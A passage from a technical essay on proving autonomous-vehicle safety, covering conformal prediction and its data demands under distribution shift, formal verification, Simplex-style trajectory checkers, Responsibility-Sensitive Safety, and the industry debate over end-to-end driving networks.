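*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical version. A doctor's 95% prediction intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older ones. Earlier work had proved that guaranteeing 95% coverage for each individual patient is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. Unless a patient's exact characteristics recur, no amount of data can rule out that this patient behaves differently from all similar ones, so an interval with that guarantee would have infinite expected length.

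Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker requirement, coverage of 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Calibrating for an overall error rate of αδ meets this requirement, and they proved that no method does essentially better. For 99% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of scenes, the prediction regions need 99.99% coverage overall. Requiring coverage only for a limited class of groups allows smaller regions. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) takes a step in this direction by reporting coverage separately for lane changes, intersections, roundabouts and normal driving.

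Even perfect coverage for each scene would not solve the kerb problem, because the groups above consist of scenes, and a step-out is only one possible outcome of a scene. If a particular pedestrian has a 1% chance of stepping out, a 99% region for that pedestrian may exclude the road and still have the promised coverage.

Calibrating only on recorded step-outs works better. The developer collects 1,999 of them and notes the probability of stepping out that the model gave each pedestrian beforehand. The lowest of these probabilities becomes the threshold above which the planner must slow down. By the same ranking argument, the chance that the next step-out falls below the threshold is at most 1 in 2,000, which is the 0.05% that the kerb safety case allows. The guarantee does not limit false alarms. If the model gave one of the 1,999 pedestrians a probability near zero, the car will slow for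 almost everybody.

### One miss in 100 is too many

The kerb safety case allows prediction to miss 0.05% of step-outs, which is five misses per million kerb passes. A 99% prediction region may miss 10,000 in the same million passes. Many of these would be harmless, such as a pedestrian who walks away from the road faster than predicted, but the guarantee does not distinguish harmless misses from dangerous ones.

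The developer can choose a smaller α, but this requires more data. If the calibration set is too small, the required score lies beyond the end of the list, and the region becomes infinite. The table gives the smallest set that avoids this. The last column uses a formula from Long and colleagues, n ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − α)), where β is the accepted chance that the calibration set is unrepresentative, here 5%.

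| Error level α | Scenes needed, average guarantee | Scenes needed, 95% confidence in this calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 5,990 |
| 5 in a million | 199,999 | about 599,000 |

The minimum sizes in the last two rows are close to the 6,000 step-outs and 600,000 kerb scenes that a developer would need to support the prediction claim by counting misses. Conformal prediction therefore needs about as much data as counting misses to support a low error rate. At these minimum sizes, the largest recorded score sets the region, so one sprinting pedestrian or one labelling mistake can make the region cover the road.

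### What a shift does to the guarantee

The ranking argument fails if the new scene comes from a different distribution. The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event A:

d(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)|.

If the score is at most q with 99% probability under the calibration distribution, that probability is at least 99% − d under a new distribution at total variation distance d. A distance of 0.05 can therefore reduce coverage from 99% to 94%, raising the miss rate from 1% to 6%. Correia and Louizos (2025) give a short proof along these lines in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* and add that estimating d is impractical without knowing the two probability densities.

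The relevant distance is between the distributions of scores. Snow changes every camera image, so the distance between the image distributions could be close to 1 even if the prediction errors hardly change. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) makes this point in its general theorem and notes that a bound based on the raw data can be much looser. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the result further with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities that a score falls below a threshold, the only kind of event conformal prediction uses.

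In a driving experiment by Long and colleagues, coverage depended heavily on the kind of distribution shift. They calibrated a constant-velocity predictor for 90% coverage on the nuScenes dataset. A region calibrated on straight driving covered only 66.9% of turning cases, whereas moving from Boston to Singapore made little difference.

Robust conformal prediction enlarges the region in advance. In one version, the developer assumes that a share ρ of the scores may change arbitrarily and that the others grow by at most η metres. The threshold is roughly the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the scores, plus η. This works only if ρ is smaller than α. Keeping 99% coverage after an arbitrary change in 5% of the scores would require the 104% quantile, so no finite region can guarantee it. A guarantee of at most five misses per million would allow arbitrary changes in fewer than five scores per million.

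### Diffusion models with robust regions

If a developer can learn how the errors depend on conditions, the remaining shift is smaller. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, published in February, do this with a diffusion model. They assume that some observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, describes how the environment has changed. Their method has four steps:

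1. Train a diffusion model on data from several environments to generate prediction errors for a given value of this quantity. Generating errors is much faster than generating whole paths.
2. While driving, measure the quantity and generate several hundred synthetic errors for it.
3. Calculate the conformal threshold from these errors and add a margin for the distance r between the synthetic errors and the real ones.
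4. Plan a path that stays outside the resulting regions, and repeat at every time step.

The theorem states that the vehicle avoids collisions for the whole run with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk. This holds only if r is a true upper bound and the planner finds a permitted path at every step. The second condition can fail in dense traffic, where the regions may leave no room.

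The test used ORCA, a simulator of moving agents that avoid each other. The vehicle drove along a two-lane corridor with two other agents, one coming towards it in its own lane. Rahaman and colleagues created ten environments by gradually moving the agents' destinations sideways. They trained the diffusion model on five and withheld the other five. The observable quantity was the agents' average sideways speed, and the target was 90%.

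Of the four versions compared, one used a fixed calibration from a single environment and often led to collisions when the vehicle planned only once, at the start. Another used synthetic errors without a margin and also led to some collisions. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where coverage had fallen, which suggests that feedback contributes much of the safety in this setting. The two versions with a margin kept coverage at the 90% target and safety close to 100% in all ten environments.

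The result shows the method can work in a scene far simpler than a street. Four of the five withheld environments lay between training environments. A 90% target also allows one run in ten to fail. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors, each planning step took up to half a second on a desktop processor, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel about seven metres.

### Who supplies the bound on the shift

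Rahaman and colleagues say that nobody can know r without prior knowledge, but they offer two ways to estimate it. The first compares synthetic errors with a few recorded runs from the new environment. The second computes a bound from how accurately the diffusion model removes noise on a small validation set, also from the new environment. If no such data exist, they combine data from the most similar known environments, which assumes the new one resembles them.

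The computed bound has two weaknesses. First, it limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square amount by which errors must move to turn one distribution into the other. The margin in the experiment is based on the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the largest such movement. If one pedestrian in 100 moves three metres further than before and the others do not change, the 2-Wasserstein distance is 0.3 metres and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is three metres. A bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance therefore does not justify the margin, and the difference is greatest for rare, large errors such as step-outs. Second, one constant in the formula is the largest value found among randomly chosen pairs of inputs, so the true value may be larger. Neither weakness caused visible harm in the simulator.

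In a safety case, the bound is therefore a claim by the developer that needs separate evidence. Prediction errors from the new conditions can test it, but none are available before the first drive in those conditions, when the bound is most useful. Estimating the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 independent new scenes, even if the developer knows the calibration distribution exactly. With that many scenes, the developer could recalibrate and would no longer need the bound.

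Robust methods give little protection if their allowance for distribution shift is wrong. Long and colleagues tested such methods with a fixed allowance on photographs with increasing amounts of noise, blur and fog. The best usable method kept its guarantee at the two mildest of five levels but lost it as the corruption grew. Without any allowance for shift, coverage fell to 50% under the strongest noise, against a target of 90%.

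The region can also cause a shift, because it changes how the car drives and so how pedestrians respond. Rahaman and colleagues leave this to future work. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calibrate the regions, drive with them, record how others respond, and repeat these steps until the regions stop changing.

The process provably converges if each change in the regions leads to a smaller change in the next round. The proof assumes that the planner responds smoothly, but a small change in a region can make a car pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right. In simulations with two and three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. On a real road, the guarantee would not apply until after the early rounds.

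### Safety chances from camera images

Conformal prediction can also calibrate an estimate of the chance that the vehicle will still be safe a short time from now. This suits end-to-end systems, which may have no list of objects to draw regions around. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) predicts this chance from recent camera images and the controller's commands. Some of its predictors use a world model that compresses the images and forecasts the compressed scene, which another network then classifies as safe or unsafe.

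The calibration method sorts predictions into bins and repeatedly draws samples from each bin. For each sample, it compares the average predicted chance of safety with the share of cases that were safe. A conformal threshold on these differences gives the bin an error bound. For example, a bound of 0.09 around a predicted chance of 0.90 gives an interval from 0.81 to 0.99.

The method was tested on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and a small physical car that had to stay in its lane. The target was 95%.

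| System | Coverage of the error bounds | Average error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 96.2% | ±9.2 percentage points |
| Cart and pole | 96.1% | ±4.1 percentage points |
| Small physical car | 98.5% | ±6.3 percentage points |

The bounds are valid but far too wide for predicting whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, where the safety case depends on distinguishing a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. They also apply to the average of each bin, which can contain a dangerous scene among many harmless ones. Mao and colleagues assume that calibration and test examples come independently from the same distribution. They hope that unfamiliar scenes will produce wider intervals, but each bin's bound is fixed in advance, so an unfamiliar scene that receives a confident prediction still gets a narrow interval.

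The method needs many examples of safety violations, which real driving data rarely contain, so these systems were chosen over the Waymo Open Dataset. Even with plentiful examples, yes-or-no safety predictions were unreliable. The most accurate racing-car predictor at 60 frames ahead labelled 18% of unsafe cases as safe, and this rose to 36% at 180 frames.

### Proofs about networks

In formal verification, the engineer defines a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and software tries to prove, without using probability, that the model's output f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. A proof covers inputs in X that nobody has recorded, and it still holds if the input distribution shifts within X.

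A toy network shows how such a proof works. Let x be a pedestrian's distance from the lane, between 0 and 2 metres, and let the network predict a movement of

f(x) = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x).

The predicted movement is the sum of two terms. Each is a ReLU, a common type of network unit that replaces negative values with zero. The engineer wants to prove that the movement never exceeds 1.5 metres. Interval arithmetic calculates the range of each term separately. Both lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the limit. The software then splits the inputs at x = 1. On each side, one of the terms is always zero, so the sum is at most 1, which proves the limit.

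Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verification software avoids checking most of these by calculating tighter bounds first, but the difficulty grows quickly with the size of the network and of X. Generative models are harder to verify because their random noise is another input. For a model like Trajectron++, the software could check each of the 25 hidden behaviour types in turn. A diffusion model with 32 sampling steps applies its network 32 times, and loose bounds from one step feed into the next.

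### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis extends the proof from one output to a whole drive. Starting from the set R₀ of possible present states, it calculates

Rₜ₊₁ = { F(x, u, w) : x in Rₜ, w in W },

where F describes the motion, u is the controller's command and W contains everything that other road users might do. If no Rₜ contains a collision, no permitted behaviour can cause one within the period analysed.

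Suppose a pedestrian stands two metres from the lane and W allows walking speeds of up to 2 m/s, so the pedestrian can reach the lane in one second. If the car is a point with the same half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking as in the kerb example, then at 50 km/h it covers about 14 metres in that second and needs about 21 to stop. If it is between 14 and 21 metres from the pedestrian's path when the pedestrian sets off, it can neither pass first nor stop in time, so no proof of safety exists. This range of distances shrinks as the car's speed falls and disappears at about 25 km/h.

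The result requires no data on pedestrians stepping into the road and no estimate of how often they do so, but it depends entirely on W, the set of pedestrian movements assumed to be possible. If W excludes running, the proof does not cover a pedestrian who runs at 4 m/s. If W includes running, the car must drive even more slowly past pedestrians, even though they nearly always stay where they are. Rule-based safe distances involve the same trade-off between covering more pedestrian behavior and driving faster.

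Cameras make the analysis much harder, because F must then include how a camera turns a street into an image. Mao and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that verifying a vision-based system in closed loop requires a detailed model of its vision subsystem and scales poorly. They could not use these methods because their setting provides no model of the vehicle's motion. Proofs are therefore more practical for a small controller that receives positions and speeds than for a large network that receives images.

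### Why "predicts pedestrians correctly" is hard to prove

A proof needs an exact statement, and two words in this property are hard to define exactly. The first is "pedestrians". No formula over pixel values separates images that contain a pedestrian from those that don't, which is why developers train networks to recognise pedestrians. An engineer can define the set of all images that differ from one recorded photograph by a small amount per pixel, and prove that the network's output hardly changes within that set, but a photograph of the same person in a different coat may lie outside it.

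The second term, "correctly", is hard to specify because a correct prediction would match the true distribution p(y | x), which nobody knows. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the property was easy to state because safety meant staying on a track or in a lane, which anyone can check from the car's position.

Engineers can replace the property with a precise but weaker one, such as "for every detected person within two metres of the lane, the model gives at least a 1% chance of stepping out". This property refers to positions instead of pixels, and the software could in principle check it for every combination of positions and speeds in a given range. If the proof succeeded, the developer could support the prediction claim without the 6,000 recorded step-outs, as with the hand-written rule.

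A model that satisfies this condition could still be wrong about a pedestrian whose true chance of crossing is 50%, and the condition does not apply to anyone the perception system fails to detect. The condition also prevents the network from assigning a very low probability of crossing to someone who is clearly waiting, and the ability to do that was the main reason for using a network instead of a fixed rule.

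## Checking a generated trajectory before the car follows it

A developer who cannot prove that a network predicts pedestrians correctly can still limit what the network can make the car do. In the usual design, the generative model proposes a path and separate software, called the validation layer, checks it. If the path passes, the car follows it; otherwise, the validation layer corrects the path or substitutes another, such as a braking manoeuvre. Much of the safety argument then depends on the validation layer instead of the network. The validation layer can be simpler than the network because it only has to recognise a bad path, not find a good one.

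### The Simplex architecture

The design, called the Simplex architecture, is older than learned driving. Crenshaw (2008) summarises a 2001 paper by Lui Sha that describes it. Crenshaw presents it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast, unverifiable sorting routine and a slow, verified one. The system lets the fast routine rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then runs a short check that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast routine takes too long, the slow one sorts the items instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast routine does.

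A driving path is hard to check quickly because its safety depends on what other people do next. Sha acknowledges that engineers often cannot tell whether a control command is correct. His Simplex architecture therefore checks something easier, whether a simple controller could still recover after the command. It rejects any command that might take the system outside the states from which that controller can recover, and accepts all others, even poor ones. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within limits that a second controller, based on the older 747, can handle.

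The safety proof depends on the simple parts of the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 introduction to the subject, identifies these as a monitor, a backup controller and the logic that switches between them. The backup can be very limited. In Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from hitting the ground, it is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that even the backup need not be verified in advance if the software checks its output while the system is running. A car could do this by accepting each new path only when it comes with an emergency manoeuvre that has passed the check. If the next check fails, the car would carry out the last manoeuvre that passed.

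*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) put a version of this design into a test car in San Francisco. A network trained on 300 hours of human driving proposed a path. Hand-written rules rejected the path if it exceeded the car's physical limits, broke certain traffic laws or came too close to the predicted path of another road user. After a rejection, the software generated simple alternatives, including emergency stops, and chose the acceptable one closest to the network's path. The table shows events per 1,000 simulated miles.

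| | Network alone | Network with checker |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Harsh braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The checker prevented 95% of collisions, counting any pass within 5 cm of an obstacle or the road boundary as a collision. But it was tested with a very weak planner that had a collision every 11 miles without it, and it might not catch the same share of a better planner's errors. In more than 150 miles on public roads with a safety driver, the checker was in control 7.9% of the time.

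### Waymo's validation layer

Unlike the checker in the classic Simplex design, which is simple enough to verify, Waymo's layer is partly learned and so needs much of the same evidence as the network it checks. Waymo's August 2026 post describes the layer as a "separate, AI-based safety system" that monitors every path the Driver proposes. It checks each path against physical limits and traffic law, using techniques that include reinforcement learning (training by reward) and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI". If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

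The layer also appears to depend on learned inputs. In a December 2025 post, Waymo wrote that the foundation model's explicit outputs make validation in the vehicle possible, and that the decoder that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them. If the model fails to represent a pedestrian, the path and the information used to check it could both be wrong. Waymo calls the layer independent, but its software may be independent even if its inputs are not. The layer could also have a separate perception system, but neither post describes one.

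Neither post reports what share of paths the layer rejects, what share of unsafe paths it misses, or what the car does after a rejection. An assessor would need all three. A measured miss rate would support a safety case far more than the claim that a checker exists.

### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an example of a checker with explicit rules. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed it at Mobileye, a driver-assistance and automated driving company. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, beginning with "do not hit someone from behind". It is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, but nobody can guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop the others from hitting it.

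For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)}.

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a_acc is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_r is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- b_f is the hardest braking the front car is assumed to be capable of.

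The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 m,

or about a two-second gap. If the rear car can only brake at 3 m/s², its braking distance grows to 73.5 metres and the safe gap to about 59.

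The proof covers the whole drive by induction, starting with the car at a safe distance. If the gap ever becomes unsafe, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula leaves just enough room for this response, so no collision occurs in the meantime, and the argument repeats from the next moment the gap is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formal verification, states safety theorems for this case and for cars driving towards each other.

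The calculation also scales well with the number of road users. The software works out the permitted acceleration for each one separately and takes the lowest as the limit, so it doesn't have to consider every combination of their behaviours. A generated path fails the check if it would make the car accelerate harder than that limit, whichever network produced it.

The guarantee depends on the assumed values. The table shows what happens if the car keeps the 40-metre gap but one assumption is wrong, and everything else goes as badly as the formula allows.

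| What is true on the road | Gap the car needed | Impact speed at the 40 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 40 m | No impact |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 45 m | 23 km/h |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 59 m | 38 km/h |
| Response takes 1 s | 57 m | 41 km/h |
| Front car stops instantly, for example by hitting a lorry | 65 m | 51 km/h |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that their safety proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, b_f, and that the rear car cannot know the front car's true maximum. A very high b_f covers more cases, but in the extreme the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set the values, which can vary with road conditions and be lower on ice or wet roads.

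The standard IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022), amended in 2025, addresses part of this problem by defining which foreseeable behaviours of other road users a safety model must consider in a set of scenarios. A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing and validating values for these behaviours. IEEE 2846 does not cover errors of perception or prediction, so a developer can comply with it even if the car fails to detect the vehicle in front. IEEE also states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

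### When an unsafe path gets through

The claim that a checker always catches an unsafe path depends on four premises. The checker must detect the hazard, and its assumptions about other road users must hold. It must not fail in the same situations as the network, and a safe alternative must exist when it rejects a path.

Seeing the hazard is the most basic of these, and no rule can make up for missing it. SafetyNet's rules used the same perception output as the network, along with paths predicted by an in-house module. In the kerb example, if no prediction in a batch has the pedestrian stepping out, a checker that uses the same batch will approve a path that passes the pedestrian at 50 km/h. In Waymo's freeway incidents in October and November 2026, the cars followed paths into closed lanes even though, by the company's description, the layer monitored those paths. Either the layer lacked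 the information that the lane was closed, or it had the information and still accepted the path, and the two failures need different remedies.

Even with perfect perception, a checker can fail if its assumptions are wrong. Vitelli and colleagues show a simulated failure in which the car was already close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. Each condition was manageable alone, but together they left the fallback path too close to the other vehicle. They attribute most uncaught failures to two gaps: the checker did not limit how close the car came to lane boundaries, and it did not fully allow for uncertainty about what others would do. A developer can widen the assumptions to cover such cases, but someone has to decide how far to widen them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, ask companies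 to be transparent about where they draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. That would at least let a regulator see which behaviours a proof leaves out.

### Failures with a common cause

Independence between the network and its checker reduces the testing needed. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) applies the principle to sensors: two independent systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together once in 100 million hours, and this can be shown without a fleet driving 100 million hours.

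Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback design uses a similar argument. The primary system makes a prediction, such as where the lane runs, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback's prediction instead. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* that if each system fails independently with probability at most ε, the combination fails with probability on the order of ε². A wrong output requires at least two of the three systems to fail. There are three such pairs, so with ε = 1 in 1,000 the combination fails at most about 3 times in a million.

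Now suppose that one in ten of the primary's failures has a cause that also makes the guardian fail, such as glare that hides a lane marking from both. These shared causes alone produce 100 failures per million, more than 30 times as many as before, although each system is as reliable as it was. *GURU* (2026), a paper on safety-critical automation, cites experience from the nuclear industry, where the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use diverse designs. In a car, separate teams could develop the two systems with different sensors, training data and methods. This reduces common causes but doesn't eliminate them, because a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road is hard to detect for almost any system that uses cameras.

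The quantity to measure is therefore P(checker misses | network proposes an unsafe path). A checker can perform very well on average across all paths and still miss a large share of the unsafe ones the network proposes. This miss rate can also rise as the network improves. Retraining removes the errors that developers know how to find, which are probably the easiest for the checker to catch, so the remaining errors may be concentrated in scenes that confuse both the network and the checker.

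The kerb safety case shows how much evidence this takes. Without a checker, prediction could miss at most 0.05% of step-outs, and supporting that claim took about 6,000 recorded step-outs without a miss. If a checker catches 95% of the step-outs that prediction misses, prediction can miss up to 1%, and supporting that claim takes only about 300 step-outs without a miss. But to show with 95% confidence that the checker catches 95%, the developer must test it on 59 step-outs that prediction missed, and it must catch them all. If prediction misses 1 in 100, finding those 59 takes about 5,900 step-outs, nearly as many as the developer needed without a checker.

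Developers can simulate a missed prediction by deleting the pedestrian's step into the road from the network's output, then test whether the checker stops the car. This takes little effort and will expose a checker that doesn't work. It cannot reveal conditions that make both the network and the checker fail, because the deletion caused the network's error rather than anything in the scene. A checker that uses a fixed rule and its own sensors is a better solution. Engineers can prove what the rule does with a given position and speed, so they need the recordings only to measure how often those sensors detect a pedestrian whom the network has overlooked.

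### What the car does instead

Rejecting a path helps only if the car has a safer one to follow. At 50 km/h, a car between 14 and 21 metres from a pedestrian who has just set off at 2 m/s can neither pass before the pedestrian reaches its path nor stop in time. No checker can find a provably safe path at that point, so it has to reject earlier any path that would bring the car into that range at that speed while someone is standing at the kerb. Simplex makes this kind of check by testing whether the backup controller could still recover after a command. A checker that looks only for collisions on the proposed path omits that test.

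*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) builds a fallback into a planner that uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short plan and carries out its first part. The planner changes its preferred plan as little as possible while ensuring that the fallback can always reach a "recovery set" of safe states within a fixed number of steps, even if perception becomes unreliable on the way. The guarantee assumes that estimation errors stay within a stated bound in normal conditions. A wider bound triggers the fallback less often but makes ordinary driving more cautious.

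Pulling up is nearly always the right way for an aircraft to avoid the ground, but no manoeuvre is always right for a car on a freeway, not even stopping. The recovery set therefore has to depend on the road and the traffic, which means the perception system must also detect the hard shoulder.

### The cost of rejecting good paths

A checker that rejects every path lets no unsafe path through, but it is useless. Even a low rate of false rejections matters because the checker runs so often. At ten paths a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a false rejection rate of 1 in 10,000 produces between three and four needless interventions an hour, assuming the errors are independent. A rate of 1 in a million produces one about every 28 hours. Developers can reduce needless interventions by requiring three rejections in a row before the car brakes, but at 50 km/h the car travels nearly three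 metres during the extra 0.2 seconds.

Redundancy makes unnecessary braking more likely if any single component can trigger a stop. *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, from DVN's trade newsletter, reports Mobileye's point that it becomes three times as likely if camera, radar and lidar can each trigger braking. A majority vote avoids this, but it ignores a sensor that is right when the others are wrong.

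In experiments with SafetyNet, passive driving rose by 29.5% when the checker was used, which Vitelli and colleagues regard as a necessary trade-off. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared an RSS checker with a design that can switch between several complete driving channels. The RSS version could not keep the car moving in the tests where an object stayed in front of it, and its interventions required braking at 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop. The version with three channels needed such braking in only one test, and only at speeds above 10 m/s. A system that can switch to another driving channel can therefore be better than one that can only brake, although each extra channel needs its own safety evidence.

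A car that leaves a 59-metre gap in dense traffic also encourages other drivers to move into it, and each one that does makes the gap unsafe again. The car can follow the checker's rules throughout such a journey and still brake repeatedly for no reason that the driver behind can see.

### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Waymo says its validation layer makes its system trustworthy, whereas a "pure" end-to-end network cannot be trusted because engineers cannot easily find out how it reached a decision. In August 2026, the company claimed that such networks do not meet its safety bar. In support of that claim, Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that even the largest AI models hallucinate, and that a car cannot reload the page after a bad output.

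The argument is plausible, but the claim rests on unpublished tests and serves Waymo's commercial interest. Waymo also trains its own foundation model end to end, so its real objection is to systems without explicit intermediate outputs and a separate check.

Several of the companies on the other side have them too.

In its safety report, NVIDIA argues for end-to-end learning on the grounds that separate modules lead to overcomplicated pipelines, while a unified model handles real situations more holistically. It also recommends adding guardrails and good uncertainty estimates to generative models. NVIDIA follows this advice in DRIVE AV, which runs an end-to-end model called Alpamayo alongside a safety-certified perception and planning stack. According to Tech Defused, an evaluator determines which of the two is active at any moment. NVIDIA also describes deterministic, rule-based guardrails,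 including automatic emergency braking. The two-stack design is close to Simplex, and two stacks with separate perception could fail more independently than a network and a checker that reads the network's own outputs. However, the version NVIDIA is bringing to market in the Mercedes-Benz CLA is Level 2, so a human driver must also supervise the system.

Waabi, which develops automated trucks, says that end-to-end systems need not be opaque. It calls its driver the industry's only verifiable end-to-end AI system and reports that it expanded beyond highways in early 2025. A launch text in Self Drive News' *Waabi Driver Unveiled* describes the software as modular, with intermediate outputs that people can interpret, so Waymo's criticism of pure end-to-end systems hardly applies to it. Interpretable outputs help an engineer find out why a truck made a mistake and give a checker something to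 examine, but they do not show that the mistake is rare.

Wayve, a London company, makes the clearest case for a single network. Its president, Erez Dagan, told Auto Express that other developers first build a full description of the surroundings and then a second layer that makes decisions from it, whereas Wayve's network goes from sensor inputs to driving actions. This spares developers from deciding in advance what the description should contain. A label such as "pedestrian, standing" leaves out the glance over the shoulder that distinguishes someone about to cross. Waymo accepts much of this point, since its components exchange learned embeddings as well as labels.

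Some outside evidence comes from *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (Dickmann, 2025), an independent engineer's account of a test drive in Germany. Dickmann moved from scepticism to cautious optimism and found that Wayve had solved a surprising number of hard problems. One morning in a development car gives some evidence of competence but almost none about rare failures. Wayve's plan to put its system into Stellantis robotaxis on Uber's network, which Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026, would be a larger test.

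Tesla's case rests on driving data from millions of customers' cars, far more than any robotaxi fleet has. Electrek, whose writer is critical of the company, reports the argument that a network trained on this data could generalise and quickly overtake Waymo. Tesla would then have a system that needs only cameras and could work almost anywhere. Electrek sees no clear evidence of this yet, and adds that new versions often bring setbacks as well as improvements. Human drivers also supervised nearly all of Tesla's miles.

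Mobileye is the strongest critic of end-to-end learning apart from Waymo. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz point out that a network trained to match human driving learns common behaviour over correct behaviour. Most drivers roll slowly through stop signs, so the network learns to do so too. This is a sound objection to pure imitation, but developers can also train an end-to-end network with rewards for correct behaviour. Mobileye notes in its slides that language-model developers do this.

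Their second objection is a theorem about combining sensors. In a toy problem, two sensors are easy to learn from and the third, which stands for the camera, is hard. All three make independent errors at a rate ε. Training a separate network on each sensor and taking a majority vote soon reduces the error to the order of ε². A single network trained on all three stays at ε for about 1/ε times as long as it takes to learn from the camera alone, or a thousand times as long if ε is 1 in 1,000. This happens because the easy sensors already give nearly the right answer, which leaves little error to learn from. The theorem shows that joint training can waste redundancy, but it doesn't establish that driving data behave like the toy problem, and more computation shortens the delay.

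Mobileye prefers what it calls compound AI, in which several specialised models work together. In Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025), RSS supplies safety principles that the system does not have to learn. Mobileye's system still includes an end-to-end output, as one redundant component that may fail fairly often. GM's *Compound AI* describes a similar compromise that keeps end-to-end learning but adds constraints, basic physics and the rules of the road. Mobileye sells this architecture, so it has as much interest in the outcome as Waymo does.

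NVIDIA, GM, Mobileye and Waymo differ less in their positions than in their slogans, since all four combine learning with some form of check. The open question is whether a driverless car needs explicit intermediate outputs and a separate checker, or whether a large enough network makes them unnecessary.

### A comparison that could settle it

Comparing the companies' records will not answer this. Waymo and Tesla differ in sensors, maps, operating areas and human supervision, and any of these could explain a difference in crashes. A fair test would keep the vehicle, sensors, training data, computing budget and ODD the same and change only the architecture:

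1. a pure end-to-end network;
2. the same network with a separate checker that has its own perception;
3. a network with explicit intermediate outputs, and a checker that uses them.

The difference between the first two would show how much a checker helps. The difference between the last two would show whether explicit outputs help or hurt, and either result is possible. Explicit outputs give the checker more information, but the network's errors carry over into the check. A pure network has no such outputs to inspect, so the developer has to build a separate perception system, whose failures may be more independent of the network's.

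An outside body would choose the scenes and keep them from the developers. The scenes should include pedestrians stepping into the road, lane closures and dirty sensors, all run in closed loop, with ordinary traffic mixed in to reveal needless braking. The body would need about 280 independent scenes per design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a design that collides in 5% of the difficult scenes and one that collides in 1%. That many scenes would be affordable on a test track and in simulation, though the results would only rank the designs, not give a crash rate for the road.

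A company with a pure end-to-end fleet could collect further evidence by running a checker in its cars without letting it intervene, and recording every path it would have rejected. If most of those paths led to close calls, Waymo's objection would hold for that fleet. If nearly all of them were harmless and the checker also missed the actual close calls, the company would have a good reason to leave the checker out.

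## Generated simulation as safety evidence

A fair test of competing architectures needs hundreds of difficult scenes. Collecting them on the road takes too long, but simulation can produce them in a day. The value of the results as safety evidence depends on how much of each scene is recorded and how much is generated.

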